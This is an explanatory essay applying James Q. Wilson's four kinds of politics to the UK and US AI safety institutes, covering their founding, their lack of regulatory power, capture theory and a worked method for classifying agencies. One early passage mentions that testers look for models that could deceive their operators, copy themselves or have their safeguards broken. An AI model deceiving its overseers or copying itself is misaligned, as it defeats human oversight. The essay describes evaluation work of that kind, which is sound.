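# Wilson's four kinds of politics applied to AI safety institutes

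## AI safety institutes and why their survival is in question

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without the power to block a model or fine the company that made it. Britain and the United States launched the first two a day apart in November 2023, and both still exist under other names. A few ministers and officials created them by executive decision, without legislation. By the end of 2024, nearly all the politicians in that group had lost office or were about to. An agency in that position lasts only if someone else wants to keep it, and it is not obvious who would.

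### What an institute does

Most of the institutes' work is evaluation, which means giving a model tasks and recording what it can do and how it behaves. Testers at the UK institute look for abilities that pose security risks, such as helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. They also look for signs that a model could deceive its operators or copy itself, and they test how easily its safeguards can be broken.

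*Our First Year*, written by Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung when they were the UK institute's director and chief technology officer, describes how the institute tests AI models. It uses automated benchmarks of hundreds of questions to measure a model's abilities quickly. For a deeper assessment, specialists in a particular threat work through realistic scenarios with the model, which is called red-teaming. The institute also runs "uplift" studies, similar to randomised medical trials, in which novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI and researchers measure how much the AI helped them.

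Ilott and Leung counted 16 models tested in the first year. At least three of them, Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were tested before their public launch, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Testing before release matters because the developer can still repair a fault or hold the model back. Testing after release needs no special permission, and it lets governments track what the best public models can do.

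Institutes also write guidance and do their own research. In July 2024 the US institute published draft guidance on preventing deliberate misuse of powerful models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, all voluntary. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, acknowledged in an interview for CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024) that government bodies rarely combine testing, guidance and research, but argued that too much was still unknown to separate them. Even developers could not always explain why their models produced certain outputs, so guidance written without new research would soon be out of date.

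### Why an institute is not a regulator

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) draws a useful comparison with cars. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. An AI safety institute runs tests and publishes some of the results, but it has no binding standard to enforce and cannot keep a model off the market.

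The institutes' founders chose not to give them regulatory powers. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023) stated that the British institute "is not a regulator", would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not designate any system as safe. Kelly explained the American choice by saying that frontier models were so new, and changed so fast, that the government needed a nimble body to study them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that none of the British, American and Japanese institutes had regulatory powers, and argued that their absence spared the institutes procedural burdens and political trouble.

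The institutes depended on the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model unless the company grants access, and the institutes had no legal power to require it. According to TIME's account, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street in May 2023 and obtained their agreement to prerelease access. The agreement was for "early or priority access", but no one had settled what that meant in practice. Officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, which are a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused. Officials found that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request and privately admitted that making it had been a mistake. They concluded that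 staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them.

British officials wanted to test models on AI companies' own computers without company staff watching, because a developer that knew the tests might tune a model to pass them. The companies agreed to keep no logs of the testing.

Companies had reasons to cooperate. Araujo and colleagues suggest that refusing might have led to stronger enforcement. Governments also hold classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, so they can test for things a company cannot easily judge. Kelly said that a serious accident would set the whole industry back. But each company could still decide how much access to give. In May 2024, a House of Commons committee raised concern about suggestions that the UK institute had been unable to access some developers' models before release, according to Wired-Gov's summary of the committee's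 report. The US institute did not sign access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic until August 2024.

### The founders and the legal basis they left

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Sunak's government had announced in April 2023 and modelled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit. The government launched the institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Vice-President Kamala Harris had announced the American counterpart the day before, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Safety Summit*.

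| Founder | Office | Part in the founding |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | UK Prime Minister | Obtained the companies' promise of access and launched the institute |
| Michelle Donelan | UK Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology | Presented the founding paper to Parliament and took the institute into her department |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce | Stayed on as the institute's first chair |
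| Joe Biden | US President | Directed the Department of Commerce to create the institute |
| Kamala Harris | US Vice-President | Announced it |
| Gina Raimondo | US Secretary of Commerce | Set it up and chose its leaders |
| Laurie Locascio | Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Housed it in her agency |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Special Assistant to the President for Economic Policy | Became its first director in February 2024 |
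| Elham Tabassi | Chief AI adviser at NIST | Became its first chief technology officer in February 2024 |

In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo strengthened the U.S. AI Safety Institute's technical expertise by naming Paul Christiano its head of AI safety (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Christiano had pioneered a standard method of training models on human feedback.

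Neither institute had a statute of its own. In Britain, ministers turned a team inside a department into a permanent one. A minister confirmed in a written answer that it reported directly to the Secretary of State (*Artificial Intelligence*, Parallel Parliament, 2024). The founding paper described the institute as "established for the long-term" and promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute showed a continued need for the money. A later government could judge that need differently.

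The US institute's role depended on presidential instructions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) tasked the institute with supporting the duties that Biden's executive order on AI had assigned to the department that same week. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. In October 2024 Biden used another presidential instruction, a national security memorandum, to give the institute further tasks, including testing at least two frontier models within 180 days. Congress had not formally authorised the institute, as the Center for AI Policy pointed out in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*. The institute's budget was $10 million, about a tenth of the £100 million given to its British counterpart.

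Other governments followed. Japan opened an institute in February 2024, Singapore converted an existing research centre, and Canada and France announced bodies of their own. By November 2024, Ilott and Leung counted ten equivalents in an international network. The network also included the European Union's AI Office, although that office does have regulatory powers.

### Costs, collective action and capture

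Three ideas from the study of politics help to explain why an AI safety institute might struggle to find defenders. The first is how widely a policy's effects spread. Costs or benefits are *concentrated* when a few parties each bear or gain much, and *diffuse* when many parties each bear or gain little. For example, the economist George Stigler wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that US limits on oil imports raised the country's bill for petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans, too little for most people to notice. The gains went to a much smaller number of oil producers and refiners, for whom the limits were worth a great deal.

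Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the many so often lose to the few. Suppose forty flats share a stairwell with a broken light. Every tenant wants it mended, but all forty households will benefit whoever chases the landlord, so each tenant has a reason to leave the chore to someone else, and the stairs stay dark. This is the collective action problem, in which people who share an interest may fail to act on it because each of them can enjoy the result without helping to bring it about. With only two flats the problem shrinks, since each tenant gets a large share of the benefit and will notice if the other does nothing. Large groups do sometimes organise, but Olson argued that a common interest is not enough to make them do it.

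Stigler added that voters, unlike shoppers, who express a preference with each purchase, cannot vote on every quota and subsidy. They give their representatives wide discretion and rarely check the details. He thought voters would have rejected the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote.

An agency that does get founded also risks *regulatory capture*, which means serving the interests of those it oversees instead of the public's. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could operate in the United States. He observed that it had not admitted a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Passengers had fewer airlines to choose from, and the existing airlines were protected from new competitors. Stigler held that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation for their own benefit in the first place.

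Later scholars have asked for better evidence for this strong claim. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that observers diagnose capture far too readily. They cite an 1892 letter from the lawyer Richard Olney, who advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission because it would come to favour the railroads as it aged. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss respond that it contains only a prediction by a man with a stake in the matter, and is no evidence of how the commission behaved.

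Their caution applies to AI safety institutes as well. Stigler listed what an industry wants from the state: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. An institute without regulatory powers can grant none of these directly, so an industry has less to gain by capturing it. But the institute needs the goodwill of the companies it examines, and Araujo and colleagues report a worry that this closeness could weaken oversight and make governments less willing to adopt real regulation. The British retreat over model weights might be an early case of this, or it might equally have been sensible bargaining, since the testers turned out not to need the weights. Deciding between these explanations would require evidence that the institute softened findings or avoided tests, which is hard to get when an institute keeps many of its results private.

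### Who was left at the end of 2024

The first founder to lose office was Sunak, whose party lost Britain's general election in July 2024. The new Labour government kept the institute and announced plans to put it on a statutory footing, which Ilott and Leung called a critical step towards giving it "the power and independence" it needed. The government had not done this by the end of the year. TIME noted that the new ministers had reason to be cautious, because they hoped AI companies would help revive a struggling economy, and those companies could invest elsewhere.

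Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024, so Biden, Harris and Raimondo would all leave office in January. TIME judged the institute's future uncertain. Many Republicans disliked anything that resembled regulation, and Elon Musk, who was to help lead a drive to cut federal spending, owned an AI company. But Musk had warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, and many rank-and-file Republicans favoured AI rules aimed at national security.

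The institutes had supporters in industry and politics. When the British one opened, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind welcomed it, as did senior executives at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. In July 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) joined an advocacy group and a technology industry association in presenting a letter from 50 organisations, which asked the Senate Commerce Committee to give the US institute a basis in law. One argument in the letter was that a statute would ensure companies of all sizes kept a voice in the standards. Bloomberg Government, in *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), found that the US institute had supporters in both parties. Congress nevertheless ended the year without passing such a law.

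It is hard to judge how much this goodwill was worth, because companies risked little by praising an institute that could neither block a product nor levy a fine, and no one had yet seriously tried to close either body. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a way to approach the question of who defends such an agency once its founders have gone. It starts by asking who pays for a government programme and who gains from it.

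## Wilson's four kinds of politics

Wilson classified government programmes by whether their costs and benefits are each concentrated or diffuse. He argued that each of the four combinations tends to produce its own kind of political fight, because each gives different people a reason to organise. The examples in the table come from *The Study of American Government* (2017), a chapter of the textbook that Wilson wrote with John DiIulio and Meena Bose.

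| | Diffuse costs | Concentrated costs |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse benefits | Majoritarian politics (Social Security pensions) | Entrepreneurial politics (safety standards for cars) |
| Concentrated benefits | Client politics (price supports for farmers) | Interest-group politics (compulsory notice of factory closures) |

The table helps predict which coalitions will form around a proposal, but not which will win. An industry that wants a subsidy may fail to get it, and a campaigner with an entire industry against him may succeed. The textbook attributes such outcomes to each side's influence and "the temper of the times".

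### What counts as a cost or a benefit

In Wilson's scheme, a cost is any burden that people believe they will bear if the government adopts a policy, and a benefit is any satisfaction they believe they will get from it. Neither has to involve money. For example, the cost of a foreign policy can be a higher risk of war for the public, and the benefit can be the protection of an ally.

People's beliefs about who pays matter more here than who actually pays. The textbook's example is the equipment that cuts a car's exhaust fumes. People may think the manufacturer pays for it, but the buyer pays a higher price and gets a car that performs less well. The politics will be entrepreneurial as long as voters think the polluting industry is paying, but would become majoritarian if they came to think that every driver was paying, even though the actual costs had not changed.

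People also ask whether a group deserves what it gets. American programmes of aid to mothers with dependent children caused little controversy when they began in the early twentieth century, because most people pictured the money going to widows and orphans. Later, some people began to picture the recipients as irresponsible women who had never married, and the programmes lost support. Similarly, politicians had supported tobacco growers simply as farmers, but once the public began to worry about smoking, it became harder to find votes for tobacco price supports and easier to raise taxes on cigarettes.

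### Client politics

In client politics, a small group benefits and a large part of society bears the cost. *Bureaucracy* (1989), Wilson's general book on government agencies, defines the beneficiary as "some single, reasonably small interest", which might be an industry, a profession or a locality. The term describes how costs and benefits are distributed, and a programme with that pattern can still be worthwhile. For example, a town that gets a new harbour at the nation's expense is a client, even if the harbour is worth building. Client politics is therefore better kept separate from regulatory capture, although the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, quotes Wilson's definition and treats the two terms as synonyms.

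The beneficiaries have a strong reason to organise, and those who pay rarely do, as with Stigler's oil quotas. American food shoppers do not know how much farm price supports cost them in food prices and taxes. Such programmes tend to pass quietly, and members of Congress often trade votes for them, so that a single bill includes a dam for one district and an irrigation scheme for another.

Wilson described the resulting agencies in a 1974 essay on business regulation, which *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) summarises in detail. The favoured industry tries to limit price competition and keep newcomers out, and it strongly influences the agency. The industry and the agency both prefer to avoid publicity, which might provoke the people who bear the costs into organising. If a controversy breaks out, they defend the arrangement as a way to ensure safety or prevent fraud.

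The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example of capture, fits this description. The historian Thomas McCraw, quoted by the Technology Liberation Front, records that the Board usually made all airlines on a route charge the same fare for the same class of ticket. Mergers reduced the sixteen trunk carriers of 1938 to ten, which still dominated the industry in the 1970s, and none of them wanted deregulation. According to the textbook, the average passenger either did not know that fares were higher as a result or did not think the difference was worth a fuss.

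Clients can be groups of individuals, such as veterans, as well as companies. *James Q. Wilson's "The Rise of the Bureaucratic State"* (Spiegel, 2005) summarises a 1975 essay in which Wilson used the Pension Office as an early case. After the Civil War, the office paid benefits to hundreds of thousands of Union veterans, and fraudulent claims were widespread. When officials rejected a claim, legislators were glad to grant it.

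However, a proposal can fail even if it costs each taxpayer little. Attempts to raise welfare benefits, for example, have met great resistance, although recipients cost the typical taxpayer little. According to the textbook, these clients lacked legitimacy because many voters doubted that they deserved the money.

### Interest-group politics

When both costs and benefits are concentrated, two organised groups oppose each other. For example, Congress passed a law requiring companies to give 60 days' notice before closing a plant or laying off large numbers of workers. Labour unions backed the bill because their members would benefit, and many businesses opposed it because they would bear the costs. Each side had enough at stake to keep lobbyists at work. The stakes can also be intangible, as when an American Nazi party wants to march through a largely Jewish neighbourhood and both sides send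 lawyers to argue before the city council.

Wilson's 1974 essay compared the laws that result from such fights to a contract or charter setting out what each side owes the other. Both sides watch the agency that administers the charter. Neither can dominate the agency permanently, and both keep trying to renegotiate the terms by finding new allies or going to court.

Wilson's texts differ on how much of this the public sees. In the 1974 essay, he expected the issue to be fairly visible because there is open conflict. According to the later textbook, interest-group politics often produces decisions the public knows nothing about. Television broadcasters and cable companies fought bitterly over who could send which signals to which homes, and hardly anyone else paid attention until their cable bills went up. People outside the two camps seem to notice a conflict only when they think it concerns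 them.

### Majoritarian politics

Nearly every American who works pays Social Security taxes, and nearly everyone will eventually draw the benefits. Interest groups matter less when costs and benefits are both spread this widely. Olson's collective action problem keeps most people from joining, for example, a committee to raise or lower the defence budget. A politician who wants a programme of this kind has to appeal to large blocs of voters.

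Arguments over majoritarian policies are mostly about ideology and total cost. In the 1930s Americans debated whether the federal government should support the elderly at all. By 2017, according to the textbook, no member of Congress wanted to end Social Security, and the debate had moved on to how to keep it solvent. Wilson also counted the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 as majoritarian. It outlawed monopolising in general terms, so no single industry had a special reason to fight it.

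An agency created this way has no powerful lobby for or against it, and how well it does depends on public opinion. US military spending, for example, rose in the early 1980s, fell in the late 1980s, rose after 2001 and fell again after 2010 as views changed about how much defence the country needed.

### Entrepreneurial politics

Entrepreneurial politics is the reverse of client politics, because a small group bears the burden and the public benefits. Oversight of frontier AI looks at first sight like an example, since the burden would fall on a few companies and everyone would benefit from safer models. How entrepreneurial programmes come about therefore deserves closer attention than the origins of the other three kinds.

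The textbook calls it "remarkable" that policies of this sort ever pass. The framers of the US Constitution deliberately made it hard to enact a new law, so a determined minority has many opportunities to stop one. An organised group that fears a new burden will be very determined, while the people who stand to gain may doubt that they will, or think the gain too small to fight for. Many such proposals fail, but others have passed, and more of them in recent decades than before.

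A crisis or scandal often starts the process of making an issue a matter for government. In a 1973 chapter, Wilson argued that organised groups can rarely change public opinion enough to do this by themselves. He attributed such changes to "dramatic or critical events, extraordinary leadership, the rise of new political elites", and to ideas that build up through the mass media. In a 1975 essay, he added that the American separation of powers makes it hard for any new programme to overcome objections. Its supporters therefore need to argue that it serves the public interest, unless it can pass with little notice, during a crisis, or at a time of extraordinary majorities.

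The textbook's main example is toxic waste. Most legislators worried little about it until 1977, when chemicals from the Love Canal dump in New York State spilled into backyards and forced residents to leave their homes. In 1980, after this and other well-publicised cases, Congress created the Superfund programme to make industries clean up their waste sites. Special taxes on oil and chemical companies paid for it. These companies had previously received special tax breaks, so the issue had moved from client politics to entrepreneurial politics.

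A crisis does not always persuade people to accept a cost. After the Arab oil cartel raised prices in 1973, Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter each felt able to propose measures that would make fuel more expensive, which no president would ordinarily do. Many Americans responded by disputing that the emergency was real.

The government sometimes takes up a problem without a crisis. In 1966, Congress passed a law imposing safety standards on cars, even though there was no mass public demand for one. Deaths per hundred million miles driven had risen slightly just before, but they had been falling fairly steadily over the long term. The textbook uses the behaviour of groups, institutions and the press to explain why the government took up road deaths when it did.

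People who are not organised need someone to act for them. Wilson's political entrepreneur, whom the textbook calls a policy entrepreneur, is a person inside or outside government who finds a way to assemble a legislative majority for an interest that nobody else represents well. The best-known example is Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. Such people share an ability to dramatise an issue convincingly. The textbook adds that they may or may not represent what the public wants. Motorists did not elect Nader to speak for them and could not dismiss him.

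In *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter, the political scientist Charles Cameron writes that an ambitious entrepreneur may find it attractive to organise the unorganised. If that works, the industry faces a standing opponent and the issue becomes interest-group politics. On this account, an entrepreneur can do more than win one vote, though few seem to leave a lasting organisation behind.

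Entrepreneurial politics can also occur without an entrepreneur. Voters who ignore government favours to the oil industry when petrol costs one dollar a gallon may resent them at three dollars, even if the favours had nothing to do with the rise. Legislators who have put up with smog for years may act after an especially bad spell leaves people with burning eyes.

A policy entrepreneur needs allies in the press and in Congress, where members can write a bill and give it a hearing. For much of the twentieth century, such allies were hard to find in the US Senate because conservative Southern Democrats led it and resisted the plans of liberal presidents. In the 1960s more liberal and activist senators arrived, and senators and their staffs began to develop new policies and build national followings for them.

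Officials had also begun to supply ideas. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan called this the "professionalization of reform", meaning partly that experts inside government had started to identify problems for it to solve without waiting for outsiders to complain. Much of the social legislation of the 1960s came from officials and their political allies.

The space the *New York Times* gave to safety in industry, coal mines and cars closely matched the attention these subjects received in the Senate. Coverage was low before an issue reached the political agenda and peaked at about the time the bill passed. The textbook acknowledges that this does not show that the press caused the laws, because reporters may have been covering what senators had already decided to pursue. But editors had thousands of proposals to choose from, and their own beliefs led them to pick safety.

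Supporters of an entrepreneurial bill usually direct it at an evil, which they illustrate with a particular corporation or victim if they can. Legislators have much to gain and little to lose by drawing attention to it. Wilson pointed out in his 1974 essay that the sponsors of such a bill have little reason to bargain, because a compromise with the accused industry would weaken the moral appeal that brought in their support. In an interest-group fight, by contrast, both sides expect to live with the result and look for terms they can accept.

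Wilson therefore expected the political process to shape the remedy as much as analysis of the problem did. A law passed amid indignation may be strict where that looks good but vague about the practical difficulties. Superfund's record is at least consistent with this. A dozen years after the programme began, the Environmental Protection Agency had cleaned up only a few of the 1,300 sites it first targeted. But the textbook attributes this to several political and administrative problems, and digging up decades of buried chemicals would have been slow under any law.

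An agency created through entrepreneurial politics starts out facing an industry that has just lost a political fight but is still organised. The agency's beneficiaries are numerous and scattered, and most are paying attention to other things. *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined*, a set of university course notes based partly on Wilson, describes entrepreneurial politics as occasional, short-lived and dependent on the mass media. The notes also stress how long the preparation can take. Environmentalists had campaigned for years before Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a book about the damage done by pesticides, gave the movement its rallying cry.

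### How the idea developed

Wilson first set out the scheme in the last chapter of *Political Organizations* (1973), as part of an argument with another political scientist, Theodore Lowi. Lowi held that "policies determine politics", so anyone who knows what kind of policy is at stake can predict how people will fight over it. Wilson agreed with this but disagreed with how Lowi sorted policies.

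Lowi classifies policies by how immediately government coerces people and whether the coercion applies to individual conduct or works through the environment in which people act. *Distributive* policies hand out grants, tariffs and subsidies case by case, and any coercion is remote. *Regulatory* policies impose rules on individuals, as traffic law does. *Redistributive* policies alter everyone's circumstances at once, as when a change in interest rates affects investors whom officials have not identified. *Constituent* policies change the structure of government. Lowi expected regulation to produce bargaining among interest groups and redistribution to produce confrontation between a few large blocs.

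Gustavsson reports that Wilson had two objections to Lowi's scheme. The first was that its types were hard to tell apart except in extreme cases, and many policies fitted more than one. The second was that its predictions failed. Some regulation does involve bargaining between organised groups, as when unions and employers fight over the definition of unfair labour practices. But in the 1960s Congress passed car safety and other consumer laws over the objections of well-organised businesses, with no comparable group on the other side. Lowi would call both cases regulation, but Wilson's table separates them because unions are a concentrated beneficiary and motorists are a diffuse one.

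Gustavsson thought Wilson had dismissed his rival Lowi too quickly. In his view, Lowi's typology concerns how a government acts on its citizens, while Wilson's concerns who would gain or lose from a proposed change. Wilson's is more useful for predicting who will defend or attack an agency.

The 1973 chapter also separated new policies from amendments to old ones. A new policy has to overcome doubts about whether government should be involved at all. Once it exists, people soon take most of its powers for granted, and the politics of revising it may be quite different from the politics of adopting it.

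In 1974 Wilson applied the scheme to the regulation of business, using other scholars' published case studies. He wanted to explain when each of two rival theories held. In the first, a broad movement or a dramatic crisis leads legislators to restrain an industry. In the second, industries obtain regulation to protect themselves or burden their competitors. Wilson left out the majoritarian cell, and Gustavsson guessed that majoritarian programmes would resemble insurance and cause little conflict.

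Wilson's 1974 essay and the concluding chapter of his 1980 book are easy to confuse because both are titled "The Politics of Regulation". The book was more ambitious, with new studies of nine agencies. In its last chapter, Wilson gave all four cells the names they still have.

In chapter 5 of *Bureaucracy*, Wilson then applied the scheme to agencies, classifying them by the interest groups around them. An agency faces client politics when one dominant interest group supports it, entrepreneurial politics when one opposes it, interest-group politics when rival groups fight over its goals, and majoritarian politics when there is no important group. This version is the easiest to apply to an AI safety institute because it does not depend on how a bill passed a legislature, and neither the British nor the American institute began with a bill.

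### The argument with capture theory

By the 1970s many scholars accepted Stigler's view that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and benefit from it. Wilson thought this was true of only some agencies. Stigler's theory describes client politics well, but it explains entrepreneurial politics less well, since there Congress imposes costs on an industry that fought to avoid them.

In the late 1970s Wilson sent several of his students to study how agencies set goals and enforced rules. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he wanted to test economic theories of bureaucracy, especially capture theory, that he already believed were misguided. The resulting book has nine case studies. Three cover the control of prices and market entry: state regulation of electric utilities, the Federal Maritime Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board. Two cover the policing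 of competition by the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission. The other four cover the Food and Drug Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Office for Civil Rights and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration.

Wilson concluded from these cases that capture theory was far too simple. He offered no single theory in its place, and compared the search for one to looking for a single explanation of disease. The lawyer James DeLong, who reviewed the book in *Models of Regulation* (1982), was only partly persuaded. He noted Wilson's admission that he had chosen the agencies "by no particular plan", and found the chapters too unsystematic to convince a reader who was not already inclined to agree.

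The nine agencies were picked without a plan, so the studies cannot show how common capture is. They can still disprove the strong form of capture theory, which claims that regulation always serves the industry. A few clear exceptions are enough for that, however they were found. A weaker theory, that capture happens often, could still be true despite all nine cases.

The studies also point to influences that have little to do with who gains and who loses, such as professional training and career plans. Lawyers, economists, engineers and health and safety specialists bring the standards of their professions into an agency, which DeLong describes as a recurring theme of the book. Some officials expect to spend their working lives in the agency, some hope it will lead to a better job, and others care most about what others in their profession think of them.

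Wilson found that fear also influences agencies, which try hard to avoid whatever would count as a catastrophe in their field. For the Food and Drug Administration, the catastrophe was approving a drug that turned out to be harmful, like thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects. Patients who might have lived if it had approved a different drug sooner were much less visible. For the Civil Aeronautics Board, the catastrophe was the bankruptcy of a major airline, and passengers' losses from high fares did not count in the same way.

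Ridicule worried officials almost as much. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration got into more trouble for requiring split toilet seats, and for a booklet warning farmers that manure is slippery, than for any of its more important decisions. The Environmental Protection Agency would not seriously consider charging factories for their discharges, because critics would have said it was selling licences to pollute. Wilson was more struck by how defensive the agencies were, and by how many rules they wrote to guard against unlikely accidents, than by the hunger for power that outsiders often saw in their many rules.

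DiIulio, Wilson's student and later his co-author, describes the thinking behind this in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies*. Wilson did not believe that agencies are "billiard balls driven hither and yon" by outside interests. When officials have a choice, some of their decisions reflect a need to manage their workload, some the expectations of colleagues, and some their own convictions. DiIulio once asked him how he could use self-interest to explain criminals but not bureaucrats. Wilson replied that a theory should capture what is most important about the behaviour it explains. He thought rational self-interest explained why most career criminals break laws, but not why most career public servants try to carry them out faithfully.

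*Interest Groups and Theories of Power in America* (2009) also draws on this side of the book for its "triadic" model, in which organised producers normally face other organised groups while government agencies act with some independence of both. The article presents this model as better than two older accounts of American politics, including Lowi's, but still unfinished.

Wilson consistently treated ideas, as well as interests, as an influence on politics. He wrote in 1980 that when an agency can choose, its choices owe a good deal to what its executives learned in college a decade or two earlier. DeLong noted that a successful theory of regulation will therefore change the politics it describes. The wide acceptance of capture theory had already strongly affected the regulatory politics of the 1960s and 1970s, and DeLong expected Wilson's four-cell table to have a similar effect.

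## How to classify an agency, step by step

Two people can put the same agency in different cells of Wilson's table, often because one is classifying the founding decision and the other this year's budget, or because they disagree about who actually bears the burden. The procedure below makes these differences explicit so that a second person can check the result.

1. Decide what to classify (the founding decision, the yearly budget, one power or one task) and at what date.
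2. List everyone who pays and everyone who gains.
3. Estimate how much each member of those groups stands to lose or gain.
4. Check whether the parties see it that way themselves.
5. Check which of them are organised.
6. Assign the cell, and write down what evidence would change it.

In an invented example, a government proposes a laboratory to test gas boilers for carbon monoxide leaks. Four manufacturers would each pay £8 million a year in fees, and 20 million households would be slightly safer.

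### The decision and its date

Wilson's scheme sorts proposed policy changes, as Gustavsson noted, so an analyst should classify a decision, compared with what would happen without it. "The boiler laboratory" is too vague to classify. Setting it up with funding from fees puts the cost on four firms, whereas funding it from general taxation would spread the cost over all taxpayers. Giving it the power to ban unsafe models would fall hardest on the firm that makes the worst boiler.

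The date matters because groups form and dissolve. In *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, Cameron suggests that the creation of Social Security in 1935 came close to majoritarian politics, since neither side was very well organised. Retired people are now one of the best-organised groups in American politics, so a proposal to cut their benefits for the sake of younger workers, who are not organised on the issue, is a case of entrepreneurial politics.

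The classification also depends on whether the decision is to create the agency or to close it. Closing the boiler laboratory would save four firms £8 million a year each and make 20 million households slightly less safe. The benefits of closure are concentrated and its costs diffuse, which is client politics. The firms and households are on the same sides as before, but the organised side is now the one that wants change. An agency created through entrepreneurial politics can therefore face client politics when someone proposes to abolish it, so anyone classifying an agency whose survival is in doubt should say which decision they mean.

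### The parties and their stakes

A list of affected parties can easily leave out those that the proposal's supporters don't mention. In the boiler case, these may include a private testing company that hopes to win the contract to run the laboratory, a foreign manufacturer that the fees would keep out, and a ministry that has to cover any shortfall in the fees. The testing company is a concentrated beneficiary, and if its contract would be worth millions a year, the proposal begins to look like interest-group politics.

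The next step is to work out the stake per member, because a group's total can mislead. Suppose the extra safety is worth £3 a year to each household. Households together gain £60 million, nearly twice the £32 million that the manufacturers pay, yet no household has much reason to care. Averages can also mislead when members' stakes differ. If one manufacturer sold most of the boilers and paid £20 million of the £32 million, it might fight the proposal while the other three did nothing.

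A simple condition connects the size of a stake to the decision to act. Let *b* be the member's own stake, *c* the cost to the member of acting, and *p* the change in the chance of success that the member's action brings about. If the member acts, the expected result is the chance of success with that action, times *b*, minus *c*. If the member stays at home, it is the chance of success without that action, times *b*. Acting is the better choice when the difference between the two chances, times the stake, is greater than the cost:

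**p × b > c**

For a manufacturer, success means stopping the proposal, and *b* is the fee it would avoid. For a household, success means getting the laboratory, and *b* is the added safety. The numbers below are invented.

| | One manufacturer | One household |
|---|---|---|
| Stake (*b*) | £8 million | £3 |
| Change in the chance of success (*p*) | 5 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Cost of acting (*c*) | £200,000 for lobbyists | £10 for an hour spent writing to a legislator |
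| *p* × *b* | £400,000 | £0.000003 |
| Acts? | Yes | No |

The household would not write even if its letter were certain to decide the matter, because an hour of its time is worth more than the £3 it would gain. A family already poisoned by carbon monoxide might value the laboratory at £20,000. If it has one chance in 10,000 of changing the outcome, *p* × *b* is £2, still below the £10 cost. If a television programme interviews the family and its chance rises to one in 1,000, *p* × *b* becomes £20 and it acts. Publicity can bring people into politics without changing what they have at stake.

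A large stake does not guarantee action either. If the other three manufacturers have already hired lobbyists, a fourth team might raise the chance of success by only two percentage points. Then *p* × *b* is £160,000, less than the £200,000 cost, and the fourth firm leaves the lobbying to the others. Cameron's next chapter, *Getting Organized and Taking Action*, covers the general case, in which members choose how much to contribute as well as whether to. Adding a member reduces what all the existing members contribute. In Cameron's model of countries paying for a shield against asteroids, each country contributes very little once more than a handful can take part.

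Very occasionally, one member of a group cares enough to pay for everything. Cameron takes an example from the philosopher Russell Hardin. The billionaire Howard Hughes, who lived in Las Vegas, liked to watch westerns late at night, but the local television station did not show them. So he bought the station and had it broadcast westerns until morning, which thousands of other people could then watch for free. A list of beneficiaries should therefore note any member with unusual wealth or an unusually strong interest, even if the group is diffuse.

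The condition leaves out motives unrelated to changing the result. Cameron imagines two neighbours in East Los Angeles, Maria and Lucy, deciding whether to join a protest against a new prison. Lucy argues that if enough people come to get the protest on television, nobody will notice two more. Maria replies that going is the right thing to do. An analyst can treat her sense of duty as an extra benefit of taking part, but it is then important to have evidence of it from before the protest. Otherwise the analyst can explain any turnout afterwards by supposing that people felt strongly.

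### What the parties believe, and whether they can act

The fourth step compares these outside estimates with what people believe, because Wilson defined costs and benefits by belief. If the boiler makers pass their whole fee on to customers, each household pays £1.60 a year for £3 worth of safety, but the politics will stay entrepreneurial until buyers realise they are paying, as with exhaust equipment on cars. Evidence of belief can come from consultation responses, testimony to legislators, surveys and what firms tell their investors. The last is a useful check on the others, since a firm that wants to avoid a fee has a reason to exaggerate it to legislators and play it down to shareholders.

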